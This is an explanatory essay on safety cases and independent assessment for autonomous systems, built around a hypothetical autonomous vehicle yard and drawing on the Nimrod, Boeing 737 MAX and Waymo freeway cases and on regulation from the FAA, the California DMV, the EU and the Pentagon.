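A *defeater* is a fact that would break a step in the argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a report that a vehicle drove at a worker last week. An undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence is unreliable, such as a fault in the clock used for the brake timings. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence, even if reliable, doesn't adequately support the claim. For example, perfect test results on dry ground give little support to a claim about performance in rain.

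Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, complain that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work." One way to avoid this is to write down, next to each defeater, a test that would expose it:

| Defeater | What it breaks | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The driving software and the protective stop use the same person detector | Independence | Replay every scene that the driving software misjudged through the protective stop |
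| Both the protective stop and the supervisor's stop use the same brakes | Independence | Disable one brake circuit on the closed course, then trigger each stop |
| The dummies wear clean reflective vests, and the workers' vests are dirty | Evidence for the protective stop | Repeat the trials with dummies in the workers' own clothes |
| Supervisors wait to see whether the protective stop will act | The supervisor's 90% | Let the protective stop succeed many times, then stage a failure in which it does nothing |
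| The hazard list leaves something out | The top claim | Compare it with the yard's accident records, and ask the people who couple trailers what is missing |
| The developer updated the software after the field trial | Evidence for the driving software | Compare the installed version with the version in each test record |
| Workers learn that vehicles give way and start walking closer to them | The context | Measure how close people pass in the first and sixth months of limited service |

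The shared brakes are the worst of these. If they fail, the vehicle cannot stop, whether the command comes from the driving software, the protective stop or the supervisor. The owner would need a second, separate brake circuit.

A shared detector is harder to notice. The owner's trial plan relies on a 99% protective stop, but the stop must catch 99% of the driving software's *own* failures, and a shared detector could prevent that. Suppose both overlook the worker in 5% of the failures, and the protective stop catches 99% of the others. The share it misses is then:

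0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6%

Without the supervisor, that gives one injury-capable event per 16,800 vehicle-hours, six times the target rate. The yard meets its target if the supervisor catches 90% of these events, but if the supervisor catches only half, the rate is still three times the target. The owner could instead fit a laser scanner that stops the vehicle for any object in its path, whether or not software recognises it as a person.

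Gohar and colleagues give a similar example from a drone that has to avoid other aircraft. Its safety case was based on the assumption that combining radio signals, radar and cameras would make detection more reliable. When individual sensors were out of calibration, combining them amplified their shared errors, and the drone sometimes alternated between "avoid" and "ignore". The proposed remedy, keeping the camera from pointing too close to the sun, should help with glare. But it would do little about radar clutter, which is also listed as a cause in the same entry, and it is unavailable on some drones. The entry therefore stays open, with the remaining risk written down.

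Hawkins gives the developer five ways to respond to a defeater: rebut it, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, add an operational argument, or monitor for it in service. For the insulin pump, experience with earlier pumps showed that some patients were allergic to the materials. The hazard log had omitted this, so the developer had to add a fourth hazard and a new branch to the argument. Hawkins advises developers to look for defeaters each time they add a level to the argument, while the design is still easy to change. He would also record defeaters that turned out to be wrong, so that later readers know someone checked them.

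### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped, most likely during air-to-air refuelling, and ignited on a hot air duct. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It took four years, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, and cost more than £3 million in consultancy fees, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

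*The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry (Haddon-Cave, 2009), called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's finding that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Preparing the safety case therefore became a matter of filling in forms. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

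The inquiry found similar faults in many other military safety cases, including obscure language and writers who might never have seen the aircraft or ship they described. Haddon-Cave (2017) later also listed a lack of input from operators and audits that checked only the process. His inquiry had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

The yard's owner can check for the same faults in an afternoon by counting the hazards still open in the safety case and asking whether the people who wrote it have ever visited the yard. The owner can also ask what the developer changed in the vehicles because of the safety case, since a case that led to no changes was probably just paperwork.

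### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, whose work led to STPA, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) that even careful people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. In a hazard analysis, engineers instead look for ways the system could hurt someone. Leveson has also suggested that regulators who read a safety case tend to adopt the applicant's way of thinking when they ought to be adversaries.

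Some practitioners disagree. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if this bias is such a big problem, the people who approve designs in civil aviation don't suffer badly from it too. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post to the same list, reports that some companies submit the same case for the same equipment both to aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases, and reports no sign of systematic bias in the latter. These are the impressions of experienced people, but nobody in the exchange had counted how many errors each approach missed.

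The Nimrod fits both Leveson's diagnosis and Haddon-Cave's. People believed the aircraft was safe before work on the safety case began, so they might have failed with another method too. But being asked to show that it was safe gave them no reason to question that belief. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, objects that Leveson gives the Nimrod far more space than she gives researchers who report benefits from safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some criticisms for assuming that developers always write the case at the end of a project, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously.

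### How well the remedies work

The most direct answer to Leveson is to have someone argue against the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby propose this in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), in which the people writing the case also search for defeaters and build counter-cases, which are arguments that the system does *not* have the properties its developer claims. In the yard, one engineer might spend a month building the strongest case that the fleet will injure someone within a year. The developer must then refute each defeater, reduce its effect or accept it openly as a residual doubt. As *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out, Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold for how much evidence is enough, so the owner still has to decide which doubts are tolerable.

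There is very little evidence that any of this makes systems safer. Hawkins illustrates his method with one simplified pump. Gohar and colleagues present two case studies and leave user studies for later. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer lists many trivial defeaters and omits the serious ones. For example, a table of forty defeaters about dirty vests and loose cables would look thorough even if it omitted brake failure.

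Quantifying confidence in the argument does not solve the problem either. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. Chris Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Independent challenge should help, but the Nimrod safety case was flawed even though the project had an independent adviser.

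Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that rigorous evidence that safety cases work is missing, and explains that it is hard to prove a safety case prevented an accident. Habli and colleagues add that the same question remains open for most other safety activities, so the lack of evidence is a poor reason to abandon safety cases for some other method. It is, however, a good reason to judge them by the tests they lead to, because a trial with a disabled brake circuit gives a useful result even if the person who wrote the argument was biased.

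The owner can also test the reviewers of the safety case, much as the yard tests its supervisors. Before a review, someone plants ten errors in a copy of the case, such as a noon trial recorded as dusk or a result from an old software version, and tells the reviewers that it contains errors. If they find only two, they have probably missed most of the real errors too.

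## Who should assess the evidence

Somebody has to decide whether the yard owner's safety case is good enough. The developer understands the vehicles best but gets paid only if the case is accepted. An outsider has less reason to accept it but starts out knowing very little about the system.

| Assessor | What they know | What they can see | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the software works and where it has failed before | Everything, including abandoned test runs | Sales and an early launch |
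| Owner | The yard, its workers and the shortcuts they take | Whatever the contract allows | Lower labour costs, but also liability for injuries |
| Accredited third party | Standards, and mistakes in other companies' products | What the developer submits, plus their own tests | Fees, often paid by the developer |
| Regulator | The record of a whole industry | What the law lets them demand | Less blame for accidents, and sometimes for delays |
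| Government test team | Test methods and conditions of use | Often the system itself and its users | Nothing from a sale, but their superiors may want the system |

### When the maker certifies its own product

In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve a model before it goes on sale. It tests some vehicles afterwards, investigates defects and can order recalls.

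This works well when a standard specifies a test that others can repeat. If a maker overstates how well a car brakes, anyone with the same car and a track can find out. But the federal standards were written for equipment such as brakes and lights, so meeting them is little evidence of how well a computer drives. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has encouraged makers of automated vehicles to submit voluntary safety self-assessments. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, most contain only high-level descriptions, and NHTSA does not approve or comment on them.

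The yard's owner can accept the developer's word on a claim that is quick to check, such as the braking distance from 5 metres per second, which takes an afternoon to test. Checking that the driving software causes at most one hazardous failure per 1,000 hours takes 3,000 failure-free hours. That is too long for the owner to repeat, so the owner needs someone independent to watch the original test.

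In August 2025, the FAA, which regulates US aviation, proposed a rule called Part 108 for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. A manufacturer would declare that a drone meets industry standards the FAA has accepted, and the FAA would decide which operators may fly it. Until a final rule takes effect, operators need individual approval for such flights, so a buyer should confirm the rule's status before relying on a manufacturer's declaration.

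### The Boeing 737 MAX

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail.

The FAA certifies airliners, but US law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

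Boeing changed MCAS during that time. In the original design, it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only in high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the wing met the air, so one faulty sensor could trigger it. MCAS could then move the tail again after the pilots corrected it.

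The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds, and they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived these staff. A jury acquitted the only one of the two who stood trial.

In its safety analysis, Boeing relied on the pilots as a safeguard, assuming that they would recognise an unwanted tail movement and respond within about four seconds. Investigators for the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic, and that Boeing had not told the FAA.

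The tests behind the four-second assumption were also unrealistic. The NTSB found that Boeing had simulated the tail movement without the sensor fault that would cause it. In a real failure, the faulty sensor would also make the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, and the pilots would have to work out which of these problems mattered.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. In both accidents, a false reading from one sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS. The FAA then grounded the aircraft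 for 20 months.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are strong evidence against letting a maker decide which design changes to tell an assessor about. They also show how commercial pressure reaches the people doing the checking. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

They are weaker evidence against delegation itself, because the FAA had delegated work for decades while American air travel became very safe. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reform, but the FAA must now check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates work on critical design features.

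The yard's safety case contains a similar assumption, that a supervisor presses stop within two seconds. Someone other than the developer should measure this response time in tests that include the false alarms and frozen video that would accompany a real failure.

### Permits in stages

California grants manufacturers of autonomous vehicles permission in three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Inside Global Tech reports that heavy vehicles must complete 200,000 of their million test miles in California. The mileage is weak evidence of safety by itself, but the order of the stages is sensible because a person on board can catch early failures.

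The California DMV evaluates the manufacturer's safety case and may hire outside technical help. Companies objected that outsiders would see confidential material, and the DMV replied that contracts would protect it.

The DMV has a lot of discretion. It must approve a testing application that is "sufficient", but it decides what is sufficient. Before it allows deployment, it must give public notice and find that the manufacturer's testing shows no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules leave undefined. This discretion lets the DMV respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when it wrote the rules. But a company can't tell in advance what will pass, and an outsider who thinks the DMV approved a vehicle too easily has no fixed standard to cite.

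Seven kinds of change, from a new level of automation to different days of operation, require a modified permit, with additional miles and documents. A similar rule could have forced Boeing to report the extension of MCAS if the list of changes was well chosen. For example, changing a person detector may matter more for safety than switching from weekdays to weekends.

The California DMV can also restrict a manufacturer's fleet size, locations, speed or operating weather. A regulator that can only revoke a permit may hesitate to act on early signs of trouble because the penalty is so severe. To spot those signs, the DMV collects reports of system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. Police can send manufacturers a notice when a vehicle breaks a traffic law, and Inside Global Tech reports that the manufacturer then has 72 hours to respond. These notices give the DMV some evidence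 that does not come from the company.

The Teamsters, a union that represents lorry drivers, has promised to challenge the rules in court, and some state and federal politicians want to overturn them. The rules apply to public roads, so operating in a fenced yard in California would probably not require a permit, but the yard's owner can still write the same stages into the contract.

The United Kingdom also leaves the decision to government. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and a company can commit a crime by withholding relevant safety information. That offence directly addresses what went wrong at Boeing. The government planned limited passenger pilots from spring 2026 and the full scheme for the second half of 2027, so on that timetable no company can get full authorisation yet.

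The United Nations forum for vehicle rules also planned a vote in June 2026 on a general regulation for automated driving. The draft combines an audit of the company, a review of its safety case, track and road tests, and reporting from vehicles in service. Governments normally have six months to object to such a regulation, so even if the vote went to plan, it could hardly take effect before the start of 2027. Individual countries would still grant the approvals, so a manufacturer should ask each national authority when it will start accepting applications.

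### An accredited third party

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to apply from 20 January 2027, still lets makers of most machines assess their own products. It requires an outside assessment for a short list of riskier products, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning and machines that contain them. A *notified body*, an organisation that a national government has designated for this purpose, carries out the assessment.

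In the yard, this could apply to a protective stop that uses a learned person detector. "Self-evolving" most naturally describes software that keeps learning in service, but it is less clear whether it covers a detector whose training ended before delivery. The developer should get a written answer from a notified body before the design is final.

A laser scanner that stops the vehicle for any object would not need this assessment, so developers have a good reason to keep the protective stop simple. Under this rule, a developer might also classify a learned detector as driving software rather than a safety function to avoid the assessment. The owner can check this by switching the detector off on a closed course. If the protective stop then fails to trigger for test dummies, the detector is serving a safety function, regardless of how the documents classify it.

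A notified body may examine the product or, under another permitted procedure, audit the maker's quality system. An audit shows whether the company follows its own procedures, but the auditor may never watch a test of whether a vehicle stops for a crouching dummy. Notified bodies have seen many companies' mistakes, which gives them an advantage over a single buyer. But the maker chooses and pays the body, and a body with a reputation for strictness may lose customers.

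Even a thorough examination of the machine does not cover how people will supervise it in the yard. The regulation requires that, where relevant, a supervisor can monitor and stop autonomous mobile machines remotely. A notified body can check that the stop control works, but it cannot know whether the yard's night-shift supervisor will notice a worker in time to use it.

### Government testers and senior officials

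The US military has independent testers and, for some weapons, requires senior officials to approve the result. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires two reviews of certain weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input. The first comes before formal development and the second before *fielding*, or operational use.

Three officials conduct each of the two reviews, the first before development and the second before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The working group that supports them consists only of government employees and serving military personnel, not contractors.

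Before development, the officials check that there are plans for realistic tests. Before fielding, they check the tests, including how the weapon performs when an enemy interferes with it. They also verify that trained operators can understand the controls, see what the weapon is doing, and switch its functions on and off. Someone must monitor the weapon in service for changes that could cause failures. A weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, mission, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

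Buyers of any supervised robot need nearly the same things. The directive applies only to weapons, but the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends the directive's principles for all autonomous systems. The guidebook also advises involving testers while engineers are still writing requirements, because access for testing has to be part of the design. It says testers have often had little involvement that early. The yard's owner should have the assessor comment on the specification, since adding a data port is much cheaper before the vehicles are built.

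The reviews have large exceptions. One covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment rather than people. The Phalanx and the Patriot both seem to qualify. These weapons still have to pass realistic tests, but the three officials do not review them. The exception makes sense if the supervisor is an effective safeguard, but that safeguard failed in 2003, when Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft.

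The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. A legislative provision in the AGORA database of AI policy, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, sets notification requirements for such waivers.

It is hard to judge how well the reviews work because there is no record of mistakes they have caught. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. The news site suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. The review requirement may still deter bad proposals.

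On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, as part of a memorandum that aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego objected a week later in a letter to the defense secretary (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases to American forces. He added that an enemy could trigger such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. Testing by the maker alone would probably miss this danger, because the maker's engineers have little practice in thinking like an enemy.

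The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for tighter definitions instead of a new policy. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the update was due by early September. The 2023 requirements may no longer be current, so a contractor planning tests should ask the Pentagon which text applies.

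Congress may also limit how far the Pentagon can relax its rules. A draft Senate defence bill would write the existing review into law, require weapons to log how they selected targets, and create a central record of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. When Liang wrote in the summer of 2026, it was uncertain whether the Senate's provisions would survive.

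### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs a Pentagon office that oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office is separate from the armed services that buy the weapons. Under the 2023 directive, it approves operational test plans for major programmes and evaluates whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met the standards for realistic testing.

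In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said that a review had found redundant and nonessential work, that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year, and that weapons would reach the troops sooner. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, replied that such a small office might not be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

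Hegseth's argument about redundancy has some merit, since each service also has its own operational testers. But the services want the weapons they test, and their leaders can ignore unfavorable results. The Army's tests repeatedly found that the Patriot misclassified aircraft, and the fault still contributed to deaths in 2003. A second office is worth paying for if it can make such findings harder to ignore, but neither Hegseth's savings figure nor Reed's warning shows how often this office has done so.

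Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate's draft bill would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. Congress can give an office a duty without enough staff to carry it out, so an assessor's legal powers are a poor guide to how much checking it will do.

### Where outsiders fall short

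Outside assessors often lack expertise. A laboratory that has certified forklifts for 20 years may never have examined a neural network, and the best specialists in a new technology usually work for the companies that build it. The owner can test candidates before hiring one by giving them a safety case with planted errors.

Reviews can also be too slow to keep up with software updates. If the yard's developer releases an update every month and a review takes six weeks, the developer will always have replaced the version under review before the assessor finishes. This delay can be dangerous, because an update awaiting review may fix a hazardous fault. In that case, the owner should halt or restrict the affected vehicles until the assessor has checked the repair, rather than choose between a known fault and an untested fix.

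The most serious problem is getting access to the data. The FAA had the legal power to ask Boeing for the ten-second simulator result but did not know that it existed. Senator Markey asked seven driverless vehicle companies how often their remote staff help, and all seven declined to tell him. A private assessor has less authority than either, so the right to see the data has to be in the contract before the owner pays for the vehicles.

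### Dividing the work in the yard

The owner can give each question to whoever is best placed to answer it:

| Question | Who answers it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Do the brakes and the link meet the specification? | The developer, with spot checks by the owner | A vehicle, the heaviest permitted trailer and a track |
| How often do the driving software and the protective stop fail? | A third party | Raw logs, every failed run and the right to choose scenarios |
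| Can the supervisors catch what the stop misses? | A human-factors specialist whom the developer does not pay | The supervisors on the normal roster, on their normal shifts |
| Is the hazard list complete? | The third party, together with people who couple trailers | Accident and near-miss records, and time in the yard at dusk |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | The owner, after hearing from the workers | All the findings, including any disagreements |

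The owner should answer the last question because it involves values as well as engineering. A laboratory can estimate that the yard will have one event capable of causing injury every two years, but its engineers have no special authority to decide that the workers should accept that risk.

**Raw logs** matter because summaries contain judgements. Suppose the field trial produces 400 protective stops that the developer labels as false alarms. If even one was a hazardous failure, the software has failed the trial. An assessor who watches a random sample of 29 recordings has only a 7% chance of seeing that one. Watching all 400, at three minutes each, takes 20 hours, which is little work compared with the trial. The vehicles should send their logs to the assessor at the same time as to the developer, so that nobody can alter them first.

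Failed runs can easily go missing from the record if the developer is allowed to call them setup errors. The assessor should number every run before it starts and require an explanation for any number without a result. This includes runs that an engineer aborted, because a tester will naturally want to stop a vehicle heading for a dummy.

**The third party's right to choose scenarios** prevents the developer from practising for the test. After the developer has reported 299 successful stops, the third party can run the 46-trial test, which allows one failure, in unannounced conditions drawn at random from those the claim covers. At 15 trials a day, this takes just over three days. The test is too short to establish 99% reliability by itself, but it can reveal that the developer's own trials were much too easy.

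**The actual supervisors and end users** must take part, and the developer should have no say in choosing them. The assessor should pick the supervisors, keep the timing of staged failures secret from the developer and the owner's managers, and interview the workers without their managers present. Workers may know, for example, that everybody takes a banned shortcut behind the loading docks, but they are unlikely to say so in front of the manager who banned it.

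The owner should hire the third party directly and pay a fixed fee whatever the result. The owner should also pay the developer for completing the trial and reporting it fully, because making a large instalment depend on a trial without failures gives engineers a reason to explain failures away. Any reward for good performance should wait until the vehicles have been in service for some time.

A developer may reasonably refuse to hand over some data, such as source code. The assessor can instead inspect the code on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. If the developer refuses this too, the assessor should treat any claim that depends on the code as unsupported.

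The contract must also specify what happens when the assessors disagree. If the third party finds the evidence about dusk too weak and the developer insists it is sufficient, the owner should not be able to overrule the third party and run the vehicles at dusk. The owner can narrow the claim to daylight or pay for more trials.

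## Deciding to deploy and when to reopen the decision

The yard's owner now has test results, a safety case and the assessors' findings, and must decide what the vehicles may do, where and when. The evidence is rarely equally strong for every task and setting, so the owner needs to be able to approve some uses without approving them all. If the evidence is strong for noon but weak for dusk, for example, refusing the whole operation would keep the vehicles parked at noon, while approving it would expose people at dusk to a risk that nobody has measured.

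### Licensing by degrees

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposes licensing autonomous systems in a similar way to drivers. The proposal came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. An authority would license a system for stated missions, in stated environments, under a stated way of operating. Just as a driving licence for cars doesn't cover buses, the licence would cover only those uses, and it wouldn't prove that the system will never fail. It would often cover people and machines as a team, so the yard's licence would name ten vehicles and one supervisor together.

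Their example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. High winds push it off course and make its speed estimates less accurate, so it may hit trees or buildings. The authority could license it first for light winds over flat ground, then for stronger winds or obstructed ground but not both, and only then for general use. The middle step is worth copying because a robot that copes with two difficult conditions separately may fail when they occur together.

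A limited licence is worth granting as soon as the work it allows is useful. Tate and colleagues expect data from that work to support wider licences later, so testing continues after the first deployment.

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* recommends a similar method called task-based certification. Testers break a mission into smaller tasks, set measures for each, such as accuracy, time and safety, and certify the system for more tasks as it matures. They do not certify it for a task if the evidence is too weak. In the yard, pulling a trailer forward and reversing it into a dock would be separate tasks, because a reversing trailer blocks the vehicle's rear sensors.

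The weak point of this method is the transition between tasks. A vehicle could pass its tests in both directions and still hit someone who walks behind it as it changes direction. Tate and colleagues acknowledge that research offers little concrete help with combining licences for parts of a system into one for the whole, so testers still need to run complete shifts.

The guidebook also suggests plotting failures over time to predict when a system will be good enough. The curve can help the owner plan a launch date, but it does not justify granting permission early. Most of the models behind these curves do not account for changes in the environment, so a curve based on autumn data predicts winter failures poorly.

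### Opening the yard one setting at a time

The yard's field trial needs 3,700 failure-free vehicle-hours, but only 400 of them have to be at dusk and 400 in rain. The dusk hours support only a failure rate below one per 133 hours. With a protective stop that catches 99% of failures, the evidence for dusk alone supports this rate of injury-capable events:

1/133 × 0.01 = 1/13,300

That is about 7.5 times the target. The true rate may be much lower, but people who couple trailers at dusk should not have to rely on evidence collected at noon.

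To approve dusk on the same terms as the rest of the day, the owner needs 3,000 failure-free hours at dusk. If all ten vehicles operate for two hours at dusk each day, the remaining 2,600 hours will take 130 days. Until then, an attendant with a stop control can ride in each vehicle at dusk. The protective stop also needs 299 successful trials at dusk.

The yard can therefore open first in dry daylight. If the field trial included only the minimum hours of dusk and rain, about 2,900 of its hours were in dry daylight, and ten vehicles can add the 100 still needed in ten hours. The yard can then open at dusk on dry ground and in daylight rain, once there is separate evidence for each, and finally in rain at dusk. This plan quantifies Nahavandi's rule that supervisors should relax limits only as far as trustworthiness has been verified.

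The owner lacks good evidence that the vehicles are safer than human drivers at dusk. With such evidence, the owner would have a strong objection to delay, since human drivers also injure people. Using attendants lets the work continue while the owner collects that evidence.

### Changes that void earlier evidence

A test result describes one version of the software, in one place, with one group of people. Tate and colleagues warn that a design change can undermine the arguments behind earlier approvals. Developers then have to both make the change and license the system again.

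A software update can invalidate evidence about parts that the developer did not change. The protective stop caught 99% of the old driving software's failures, but that figure depends on how the software fails. Suppose the old version usually fails by not slowing for people ahead, which the stop handles well, while the new version usually fails by swinging trailers wide on tight turns, which the stop cannot detect. The unchanged stop will then catch a much smaller share of failures.

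An update can also hide a fault. Tate and colleagues describe a bug in the Boeing 787's ADS-B equipment, which broadcasts the aircraft's position. Developers built a check for misaligned data packets into an error-handling routine but did not monitor that routine during testing, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. In the yard, an update could make the driving software depend more on the protective stop without causing visible trouble. Testers should compare how often the stop triggers per 1,000 hours before and after each update.

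The owner can choose what to retest by marking every claim in the safety case that depends on the changed part. The developer can then replay old recordings through both versions. If the versions make different choices in, for example, 120 of 40,000 recorded encounters with people, engineers can study all 120 and stage the worst on the closed course. Replay cannot reveal failures in situations that nobody has recorded, so the new version still needs time in the yard. If the developer has no good argument that it is at least as safe as the old one, it needs the full 3,000 hours with attendants on board, which is about three weeks of normal work. Monthly updates would keep attendants in the vehicles most of the time, so two updates a year, plus urgent repairs, would be more practical.

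**A new site** has different conditions from those in the tests. The guidebook's example is a ground vehicle designed for fully marked American roads that is later needed in Britain or on unmarked roads. The task can also change while the site stays the same. Crews learned to use the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, against moving vehicles. Similarly, the yard's managers might start sending vehicles through the staff car park to save time, so the permission has to name the allowed routes.

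**A higher ratio of robots to supervisors** can invalidate the evidence about the supervisor even if the vehicles are identical. With 15 vehicles, each would have to run about seven and a half hours between interventions, instead of five, to leave the supervisor free 90% of the time. The risk to workers in the yard would also rise by 50%, even if the rate of injury-capable events per vehicle-hour stayed the same. Fifteen vehicles accumulate 75,000 vehicle-hours a year, so a fleet that exactly meets the target would have an injury-capable event every 16 months instead of every two years.

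Some robots keep learning in service, so they change even without an update. The guidebook describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, including ones it needs to cross. Test results for such a robot show only how it behaved when it was tested. The yard's owner should forbid learning in service, because otherwise nobody can say which version the evidence describes.

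| Change | Evidence that usually still holds | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| New driving software | Brake and link timings | Replay, the stop's performance on the new version's failures, hours in the yard |
| New detector in the protective stop | Link timings, the driving software's failure rate | All 299 stops in each approved setting |
| Second yard | Braking on similar ground | Hazard list, radio coverage, silent running, a new field trial |
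| Fifteen vehicles per supervisor | Stops in front of dummies | Staged failures, and a shift in which all 15 vehicles stop at once |
| Longer trailers | Detection of people ahead | Braking, turning and reversing |

### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo's freeway service shows how hard it can be to verify a repair. Passengers in California could first take freeway trips in November 2025, though the company's cars had already driven themselves on freeways for years (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). Waymo later allowed freeway driving in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

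Waymo described the first problems in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo explained that the driving system had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

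Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In June, it recalled the driving software on all 3,871 vehicles that could use freeways without a driver. The remedy was new operating procedures and software to keep cars out of construction zones and detect when they were in one. Freeway service resumed in late July, beginning in Phoenix. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the update included better scene recognition and changes to routing.

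Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the cars entered closed lanes again that autumn, in eight events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three apparently happened at an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

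On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports. The agency called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of 18 May. The ban applies to both commercial service and driverless testing until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem.

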